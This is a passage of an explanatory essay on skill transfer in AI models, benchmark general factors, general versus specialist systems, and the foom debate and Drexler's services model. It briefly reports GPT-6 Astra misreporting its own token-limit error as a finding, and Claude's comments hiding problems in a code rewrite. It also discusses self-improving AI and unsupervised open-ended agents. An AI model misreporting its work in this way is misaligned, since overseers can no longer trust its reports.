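The researchers then trained models on several subjects in sequence. A model that learned mathematics first and science second scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. The reverse order gave 78% and 25%, so the later mathematics training had pushed the science score back to the level of guessing. With three subjects, the differences were larger still:

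| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

The gradient example helps explain why mixing worked better than the worst order. While a model trains only on mathematics, its loss doesn't measure its performance on science, so an update can make that performance worse. When the subjects are mixed, the loss at each step includes all of them. But the example doesn't explain why performance on mathematics was also worse when it came after science, and Yang and colleagues say they haven't found the cause.

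One model trained on all three subjects together did slightly better on average than three models trained on one subject each. This is some of the best evidence here that sharing can help, but most of the advantage comes from logic, where the comparison is uncertain. The logic-only model scored 97.7% during its training run but 88.1% in the final comparison, and the combined model did not beat the higher score.

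### Learning to predict a terminal

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes a different kind of training, in which the model learns to predict what a computer environment will return after an action. For instance, if an agent types a command into a terminal, the model has to write the output the terminal would produce.

In one experiment, the team applied reinforcement learning to terminal data alone, then tested the model's predictions in four domains:

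| Domain | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

The three other domains improved even though the model got no training on them at this stage. The Qwen Team concludes that the model had learned general facts about how environments work, such as how one error leads to another. That may be part of the explanation, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very early to have learned much that is new. As in the mathematics experiment, training may mostly have brought out abilities the model already had. The four domains are also fairly similar, since all of them involve text that computers produce.

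These scores measure how well the model predicts an environment, not how well it acts in one. To test acting separately, the team trained a model to predict environments, without letting it call any tools, and then gave it tasks that required many steps and tool calls. Its scores rose by 11.3 and 9.7 points on two tests of everyday computer work and by 9.0 points on a test of tool use, although the prediction training didn't cover the domains of any of these tests.

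This is stronger evidence of transfer, because predicting a result and choosing an action are different skills. It also fits an old argument that an agent should learn a model of the world because it can choose better if it can foresee the consequences. But Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on almost any subject can improve a model's mathematics, so part of the gain could come from the extra training rather than from what the model learned to predict.

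### Models that are good at one test tend to be good at others

Comparing many finished models provides another kind of evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked models on a set of benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

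Epoch AI warns that some of these correlations between benchmarks rest on as few as five models tested on both. Benchmarks that cover many years of models will also correlate with each other, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. He noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the difference between people. The usual way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains.

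Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to AI benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half of the variation between models. Every benchmark contributed to it positively, from graduate-level science questions to repairing software, so it looks like general ability. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from models with similar results, which could make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

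The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers to complete tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute (not Makin's co-author) examined how the general factor has changed over time. He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% typical of human test scores.

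Steady progress could explain much of that, so Krakauer removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicted. The first component still accounted for 77%, so the general factor doesn't just reflect the difference between old and new models.

Krakauer also argues that it has weakened as companies have begun to specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among models from the following months, and 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor, so the decline is suggestive at best.

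Krakauer's argument that models trade off skill in one area against skill in another is less convincing, because the calculation behind it tends to produce negative correlations by itself. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks were negative. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. What remains for each model must add up to roughly zero, so if one number is above zero, others must be below it. The correlations Krakauer found averaged −0.24, close to the −0.25 expected for five benchmarks with equal variation and no trade-off between skills.

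### Why a general factor doesn't prove transfer

A general factor would appear even if no skill ever helped another. Suppose that a company sells three separate networks as one product. One does mathematics, one does programming and one does biology, and they share no weights. Each year the company trains all three on more data:

| Version | Mathematics | Programming | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
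| First | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Second | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| Third | 80% | 75% | 85% |

All three tests rank the versions in the same order, so every rank correlation is 1, and a single component accounts for almost all of the variation. But what one network learned could not have affected another.

Real models differ in the same way. A company with more money can train a larger model on more data of every kind, and that model will do better on most tests. Removing the effect of release dates, as Krakauer did, doesn't solve the problem, because two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training data.

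A weak general factor also wouldn't prove that skills don't transfer. If practice at programming raised every model's mathematics score by the same amount, the differences between models would stay the same, and so would the correlations, which depend only on those differences.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and models improve at everything because customers want models that can do everything and companies pay for that work. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is also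 evidence for the contingent world, although they might spend that money even if the training transferred well.

The training experiments fall between these two extremes. Practice at one subject often helps with another, but usually much less than direct practice does, and some of the benefit may come from the model making better use of what it had already learned. Most of these experiments used small models, so transfer might be stronger in the largest ones.

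Epoch AI suggests testing leading models on an unusual task that nobody has trained them for, to see whether the models that are best overall also do best on it. Chess is a poor choice because published games and chess problems are common in training text. Outsiders rarely know what data a company trains its models on, so they can't easily tell which tasks are new to a model.

The answer affects how evenly AI would improve. If skills transfer widely, progress in programming should bring progress in fields that few companies care about. If they don't, one network could still become good at almost everything, but only if someone pays to train it on each new field.

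## Software, proteins and mathematics: general models against specialist systems

An OpenAI customer can ask the same model to fix a bug, answer a question about prime numbers and design a machine part. If it does all three well, a single general learner may have mastered them, but the results could also come from heavy practice in each field or from tools and specialist models that the system uses.

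### One model's scores in different fields

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, compares it with the company's previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
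| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% |

Some tests are harder than others, so scores can't be compared across rows, but the changes in them are informative. The score rose by 42 points in one kind of scientific work and by 0.4 points in the life sciences, where there was plenty of room to improve. On a test of reading printed music, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. The same improvement can raise scores by different amounts on different tests, but gains this uneven suggest that training in particular fields mattered. OpenAI credits part of the progress in office work to "targeted training for professional environments".

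However, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Practice at spreadsheets or programming can't have taught it the rules of those games, so some of its skill evidently carries over to new tasks. But the games give quick, exact feedback, which much professional work lacks.

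General models also differ in what they are best at, even though models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude's 167.

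### Rewriting a program of half a million lines

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must free memory themselves once the program no longer needs it. Many of Bun's bugs came from forgetting to free memory or freeing it twice. The compiler for Rust, another programming language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

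In May 2026 Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the time at 11 days and the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
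2. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust code and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw the new code but none of the reasoning behind it.
3. Other copies worked through the compiler's error messages until the program compiled.
4. They then ran Bun's existing tests and repaired whatever failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

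At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once. The writers and reviewers were all general language models, with no separate network for reviewing code. Their division of labour came from their instructions and the information available to each copy.

Sumner made the main decisions, including keeping the new program as close as possible to the old one. Early on, the copies kept overwriting each other's work, so Sumner had to ban the commands that caused this. When the code had a recurring fault, Sumner usually changed the instructions and let Claude redo the work.

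The tests did much of the checking, with more than a million checks on each operating system. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new program without translation. They still missed some faults, and Sumner counts 19 things that the rewrite broke, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, whereas Rust's "debug_assert!" skips that code in the version that users receive.

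Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is not a neutral account. But the rewritten program is in use. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of it in an ordinary installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The rewrite shows that a general model can do large-scale engineering work. A faithful translation is an unusually favourable case, though, because the old program already defines the right behaviour, and a computer can check the new program's behaviour against it thousands of times a day. A model has much less to check its work against when it has to decide what a program should do.

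### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on the jobs its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision.

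Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, and still none met the standard for employees.

In the October round, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but made a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. But Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

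Planning research and designing graphics have little in common, but a computer cannot easily tell good work from bad in either. The weak results therefore look more like the effect of poor feedback in training than of a missing module for one subject. This is only a guess, since 11 tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and companies may have collected less training data for such work.

### Proteins: the specialist line

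A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it can do. Biologists used to find each shape through slow laboratory work. In 2021 John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold is a specialist system in both its training data and its design. It learned from the many thousands of protein shapes that biologists had worked out. It compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together over time. Its network also estimates how every pair of amino acids is related in space. It updates these estimates three amino acids at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. This built-in bias suits objects in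 space but wouldn't help with grammar.

GPT-4b micro is a language model that OpenAI specialized for proteins. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) explains that the developers started with the weights of a scaled-down GPT-4o, a general model. They then trained it on a data set of mostly protein sequences, along with biological text and protein structures written as tokens.

Scientists at Retro Biosciences used GPT-4b micro to redesign SOX2 and KLF4, two of the proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. The proteins have 317 and 513 amino acids respectively, and the number of possible variants has about a thousand digits. More than 30% of the model's versions of SOX2 were better than the natural protein at switching on stem-cell markers, although they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. In traditional screens, fewer than 10% of candidates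 typically succeed. For KLF4 the success rate was nearly 50%, compared with one success in 19 for earlier attempts guided by experts.

These are good results for a specialist built on general weights. But the comparison is with older laboratory methods, not with a network trained from random weights on the same protein data, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o's general knowledge helped. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not decided whether to build the technology into its reasoning models or keep it as a separate tool.

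### Proteins designed by a general model

OpenAI's November 2026 report on GPT-6 describes a test of whether general models could design proteins without a specialist model to generate the designs. For one target, GPT-6 proposed how the new protein and the target might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit, according to 凤凰网.

In the first laboratory experiment, specialist models supplied the sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose the candidates. A company called Onava made and tested them, and the 35 successes among 322 designs, or 10.9%, were spread unevenly over the five human proteins that served as targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the numbers:

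| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

In the second experiment, the models wrote new amino-acid sequences for proteins whose structure was already known. They redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9%, but the task was easier because the models started with proteins that already worked.

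Neither experiment tested a protein that a general model had designed from start to finish. A specialist model generated the sequences in the first experiment, and the structures in the second came from nature or human designers.

OpenAI also compared its general models with specialist systems, mostly on a computer. The table adds the laboratory result for RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, from the paper that introduced it:

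| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialist system |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | Proteina, 17.1% |
| Fit a small molecule to a protein | 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |
| Design a small binding protein (laboratory) | 10.9% | RFdiffusion, 19% |

The 43.7% came from an internal research model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same task. The two laboratory rates come from separate studies with different sets of targets, so they do not show that RFdiffusion is almost twice as good. The computer tests may favour the general models because some of their results could reflect memorised answers, as oaoage notes.

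The general models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the job AlphaFold was built for. This could be a domain where an ordinary network lags until engineers add a part designed for it, but it isn't a clear example. AlphaFold also had training data chosen for that job, and nobody has shown that a general model would still lag after the same amount of training on it.

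In a fairer laboratory test, the general model would write the sequences for its own shapes and choose its own candidates. Researchers would make equal numbers of its designs and RFdiffusion's for the same targets. Even if the two systems tied, much of the work of making a medicine would remain, since a protein that binds to its target may still be unstable, ineffective or unsafe.

In other biological work, specialised training seems to add little. On BixBench, a test of analysing biological data, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind got 75.1% right and the general GPT-5.4 got 73.2%, according to notes published on prg-sh.pages.dev (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists acknowledge language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Biologists use language models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and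 programming, so these models often complement the specialised tools.

### From olympiad specialists to general models in mathematics

In mathematics, general models took over from specialist systems within about a year. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, could only do geometry. It paired a language model, trained on 100 million artificial examples, with a hand-written program that derives facts about a diagram. When the program could not finish a proof, the language model suggested a point or line to add.

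AlphaProof (July 2024) applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which earned a silver-medal score. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

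In 2025 general language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the same contest. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. Reaching that level no longer required the hand-written geometry program or the proof checker. However, the models had received intensive training in mathematics. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model on problem-solving and theorem-proving data and given it a selection of good solutions.

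General models have since helped produce new mathematics. OpenAI describes two results on the gaps between prime numbers that GPT-6 Astra helped prove. Primes become rarer along the number line, but some pairs remain close together. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and the new result lowered it to 186. The other result, on unusually large gaps, improved part of a formula that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI sells the same model for programming and office work, so it is a better example of general ability than AlphaProof, which could only do mathematics.

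The largest results have come from many copies of a model working together. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, their combined working time was about 100 years.

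A computer has checked the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on trust in OpenAI. It is less certain how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Proof checkers confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. The issue came up again in November with an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI endorsed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

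### Designs that somebody has to build

Software and proofs suit a system that learns from quick, exact checks, but a machine, a circuit board or a bridge can fail in ways that appear only after it is built. GPT-6 Astra's 95.9% on BenchCAD shows that a general model can do much of the drawing in mechanical design, but not whether the parts it draws would survive years of vibration or whether a factory could make them cheaply.

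Models score much lower on harder engineering tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. Fourteen specialised companies helped make the tasks representative of real work. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 19.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%.

Those scores cover all 11 fields, so they are only indirect evidence about hardware. They also understate what some models can do, because safety filters blocked part of the work in biology and cybersecurity, and the legal and finance tasks gave no credit for partly correct answers. Still, scores below 20% show that a model can nearly master a mathematics benchmark and remain far from reliable professional work in other fields.

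### Do the tools count as modules?

The claim that general models do all this "without separate modules" is easiest to defend as a claim about weights. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra as one model for programming, mathematics and design. But companies reveal little about how their models are built, so outsiders can't rule out that engineers reserved parts of them for particular subjects.

The claim doesn't cover what the training contained. A network with no module for mathematics can still have learned its skill from millions of mathematical problems. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can sometimes handle new tasks without such practice, but the uneven gains across fields suggest that they often need it.

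The claim is often false as a description of a working system, but the tools contribute in very different ways. A compiler or proof checker rejects faulty work without producing anything better. Claude had to write the Rust code itself, and the compiler's error messages only showed it where to look. The specialist models in the first protein experiment did more, because they wrote the sequences, an essential part of every design. The code that GPT-6 writes for itself while designing a protein differs from both kinds of tool, since the knowledge in it comes from the model's own weights.

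Using a compiler doesn't make Claude a less general learner. Human engineers also run simulations, look up values in tables and use compilers to find their mistakes, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence or need a separate brain area for each program. A test of general intelligence that banned tools would disqualify almost every working engineer.

The comparison with humans works less well when the tool contains the skill in question, as the specialist models in the first protein experiment did. It shows that needing such a tool is not unique to AI, but it doesn't show that the tool is unnecessary. Somebody still had to train a specialist network on protein data.

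People also contribute judgement that their tools lack. Sumner noticed when Claude's long comments justifying workarounds were hiding problems, and told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject it. In the Epoch experiment, nothing warned GPT-6 Astra that its token limit was too low, and it mistook its own error for a discovery.

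## One architecture or many parts: the dispute over how advanced AI would develop

General models now do much of the work in programming and mathematics by themselves, but they still rely on specialist networks for some skills and on people for judgement. Forecasters disagree about whether this reliance will last. Some expect a single general learner to take over one field after another, while others expect advanced AI to remain a collection of parts that many people build and improve.

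### The debate about "foom"

Yudkowsky and Hanson began arguing about this in 2008, four years before large neural networks became the leading approach to image recognition. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in ability, in which one AI improves its own design, uses each improvement to make the next, and within weeks or even hours becomes far more capable than anything else in the world.

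Hanson started from an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart came closest to this plan. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and he wanted the team to use its inventions to invent still better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming extraordinarily productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users, as well as a few big ones.

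Yudkowsky thought the human brain was a better precedent. He attributed people's success in outcompeting animals that had been around for millions of years longer to the brain's design. He guessed that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them major, separated the programs of the time from superhuman AI. Hanson instead credited language, which lets people pass on what they learn. He argued that if a small group with improved brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has much more accumulated knowledge.

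Yudkowsky and Hanson largely agreed on what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. Its lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and shrinks if information leaks, competitors share standards, or they need each other's products. Yudkowsky expected a runaway winner in AI, mainly because an AI can produce a better AI, while Hanson expected AI to develop more like an ordinary industry.

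### The argument from AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go entirely through self-play, was evidence for his side. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his argument in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* runs roughly as follows:

1. According to Hanson, skill in a field depends on knowledge that people have built up over a long time and on components from many companies. This should stop any one AI project from making rapid gains in many fields.
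2. Go players had built up such knowledge over centuries.
3. AlphaGo Zero used none of it, had a simpler design than the original AlphaGo, and was the strongest version so far.
4. A single laboratory built it, from ideas that were already public.
5. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, and no program had to redesign itself for that to happen.
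6. Accumulated knowledge and a market in components are therefore weaker barriers than Hanson thinks, and fast gains by one project are more likely.

Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaGo isn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But if programs that lack whatever makes people so versatile can progress this fast, he sees no reason to expect an AI that has it to progress slowly, one field at a time.

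Hanson replied that he had never doubted that a simple tool could be superhuman at one class of problems. Computers have long been better than people at sorting lists and fitting trends to data, and both methods are useful in many fields. In his view, AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool, but researchers still did not know how many general intelligence requires. He added that most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that managing this complexity is usually harder than finding the right tools. Even the team that found the last missing tool would therefore not overtake the rest of the world.

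He also compared an AI that could do almost every job in an economy to a nation, and a Go program to one company's product. A single invention can transform a product, but a nation's growth is much steadier because it combines a great many inventions.

How far AlphaGo Zero should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before × *P*(result if Yudkowsky is right) / *P*(result if Hanson is right)

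Suppose someone thought the two views equally likely, and gave such a program a 30% chance of appearing by 2017 if Yudkowsky was right and a 20% chance if Hanson was. Its appearance would then move the odds to 1.5 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, or 60% against 40%. Yudkowsky admits that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, so the result was surprising even on his own view, but his argument holds as long as it was more surprising on Hanson's. Hanson replies, in effect, that the result was about equally likely on either view.

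### From Go to everything else

Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if other fields resemble Go in the ways that made AlphaGo Zero possible. The program could play millions of games, had the exact rules and received a clear result at the end of each game. Chess and shogi have the same features. MuZero could plan without being given the rules, but it still needed a score and practice that was easy to repeat.

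DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, is a useful test because players of the game can't see the whole map. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading language model, points out that AlphaStar needed human games to get started. The essay wrongly lists OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, as a second example. That program learned by playing against itself from random weights, although its developers gave it hand-designed rewards for intermediate goals. Learning in complicated settings therefore doesn't always require human games, but it has required some human guidance.

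Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of objection. He wrote that Hanson's defenders would now have to assume the world is full of facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly, although people learn them from each other. Some facts are like this, because only slow experiments reveal them. Suppose a new alloy takes ten years to develop, five spent thinking and five waiting for test pieces to corrode. An AI that thinks a million times faster would still need about five years, unless it could choose better tests or run more of them at once.

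AlphaGo Zero's success at Go was also less complete than it seemed in 2017. Amateurs have since learned to use the ring attack to beat KataGo, a superhuman program that learns in much the same way.

So the result supports Yudkowsky for fields where a system can practice easily and a computer can check the outcome. Those fields matter more than Hanson's comparison with sorting lists suggests, because they include much of programming and mathematics. They don't include most engineering, medicine or business, where a mistake may take years to show up.

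### How the forecasts have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also compares the smaller forecasts in the debate with later events, asking which man's followers would have been more surprised:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising approach to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or brains copied onto computers? | AI | Copied brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
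| Would an improvement to one AI help others? | Seldom | Yes | Hanson |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs converged | Hanson, but disputed |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and knowledge | Hanson |
| Does an AI need human knowledge? | Little, with the right design | A great deal | Unclear |

The essay puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. His clearest success concerns computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from that year, or even from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Instead, the computing power used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which is a fair description of those years.

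Yudkowsky says today's researchers need so much computing power because they aren't clever enough to manage with less. No experiment has ruled this out. But how AI develops depends on the people who build it, so he should have allowed for their limits in his 2008 forecast.

Commenters on the essay dispute the verdict on sharing, pointing out that one language model can hardly learn from another except by training on its output, and that companies usually discard old models and start again. Evidence from QUEEN, a chess model that reads the internal activity of Leela's network, suggests an answer between the two positions. The transfer worked, but only after a lot of training in how to interpret that activity.

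Yudkowsky predicted the breadth of a single system better than Hanson did. One network design now handles text, pictures, chess and proteins, and one set of weights can do programming, mathematics and mechanical drawing. Yudkowsky says that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had predicted, and that Hanson didn't expect anything like it. He also recalls telling Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The essay's writer couldn't find that remark in the published debate, but did find a related claim that no AI could match people at biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs.

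Hanson was partly right. He predicted that AI designs would converge, as designs for most technologies do after an early period of variety, and the spread of the transformer fits that prediction well. But he didn't expect a single trained network to be good at so many things.

Separating a network's design from what it has learned resolves part of the disagreement. The program that defines a language model is short, as Yudkowsky would expect. The model's ability comes from billions of weights trained on a large share of everything people have written. This fits Hanson's prediction that superintelligent machines would owe their powers mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

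No project has pulled far ahead, either. Epoch AI's index of general ability put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A simple design may help keep such gaps small, because rivals can copy one good idea more easily than thousands of details. This is a problem for Yudkowsky, who expected both that a few insights would be enough and that one project would keep its lead.

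Still, none of this tests his central forecast. As MIRI's post explains, his argument for foom was mostly about AI that improves itself, whereas people directed nearly all the progress that the essay examines. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, treats such self-improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger models with more data, new technical approaches and better coordination between AI agents.

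### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler criticises the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind that pursues its own goals, which he thinks is misleading. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a limited job.

A service is an AI system that delivers a limited result, using limited resources, in a limited time. *AI Services (CAIS)* gives the example of a superhuman translator. It would need detailed knowledge of history, science and engineering, but it would still be a service because it finishes each translation and stops. An AI told to make its owner as rich as possible, by any means and with no end date, would not be a service.

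To design a bridge, one service might propose a shape, another simulate the loads on it, another estimate the cost and another check the building regulations. General intelligence would belong to the collection rather than to any one service. Some services would do AI research and produce new services. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that the collection could therefore improve very quickly and surpass people before anyone had built a single general agent. Drexler's model allows for progress as fast as Yudkowsky expects, without relying on such an agent.

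The most important objection is that the report hardly discussed foundation models, large networks that a company trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, which still accepts much of the report, says the report gave the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. Companies mostly don't do this; a translation service and a programming service, for example, may run on the same weights.

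Four years later, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* took language models into account but still treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The rewriting of Bun in Rust shows how both sides can be right. Each copy of Claude had a bounded job and the project had a definite end, so the working system looked much like a set of services. But all the copies used a general model, so the objection is correct about the weights.

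Sharing one network across tasks matters for safety. A translation system that shares its weights with a programming system might be able to write a computer virus, which a translation system with its own small network can't do. Only the shared system's instructions, its permissions and the filters around it keep it to translation.

Another objection is that companies may build open-ended agents for profit, whether or not anyone needs them. Even if a set of services can do everything useful that a single agent could, somebody has to choose and supervise the services. An owner who mainly wants profit would pay a lot for an agent that finds its own opportunities and needs no supervision.

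Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks services may be safer and easier to control than agents, but worries about malicious users. For example, a system that designs a dangerous virus and then stops would still count as a service.

### The Bitter Lesson

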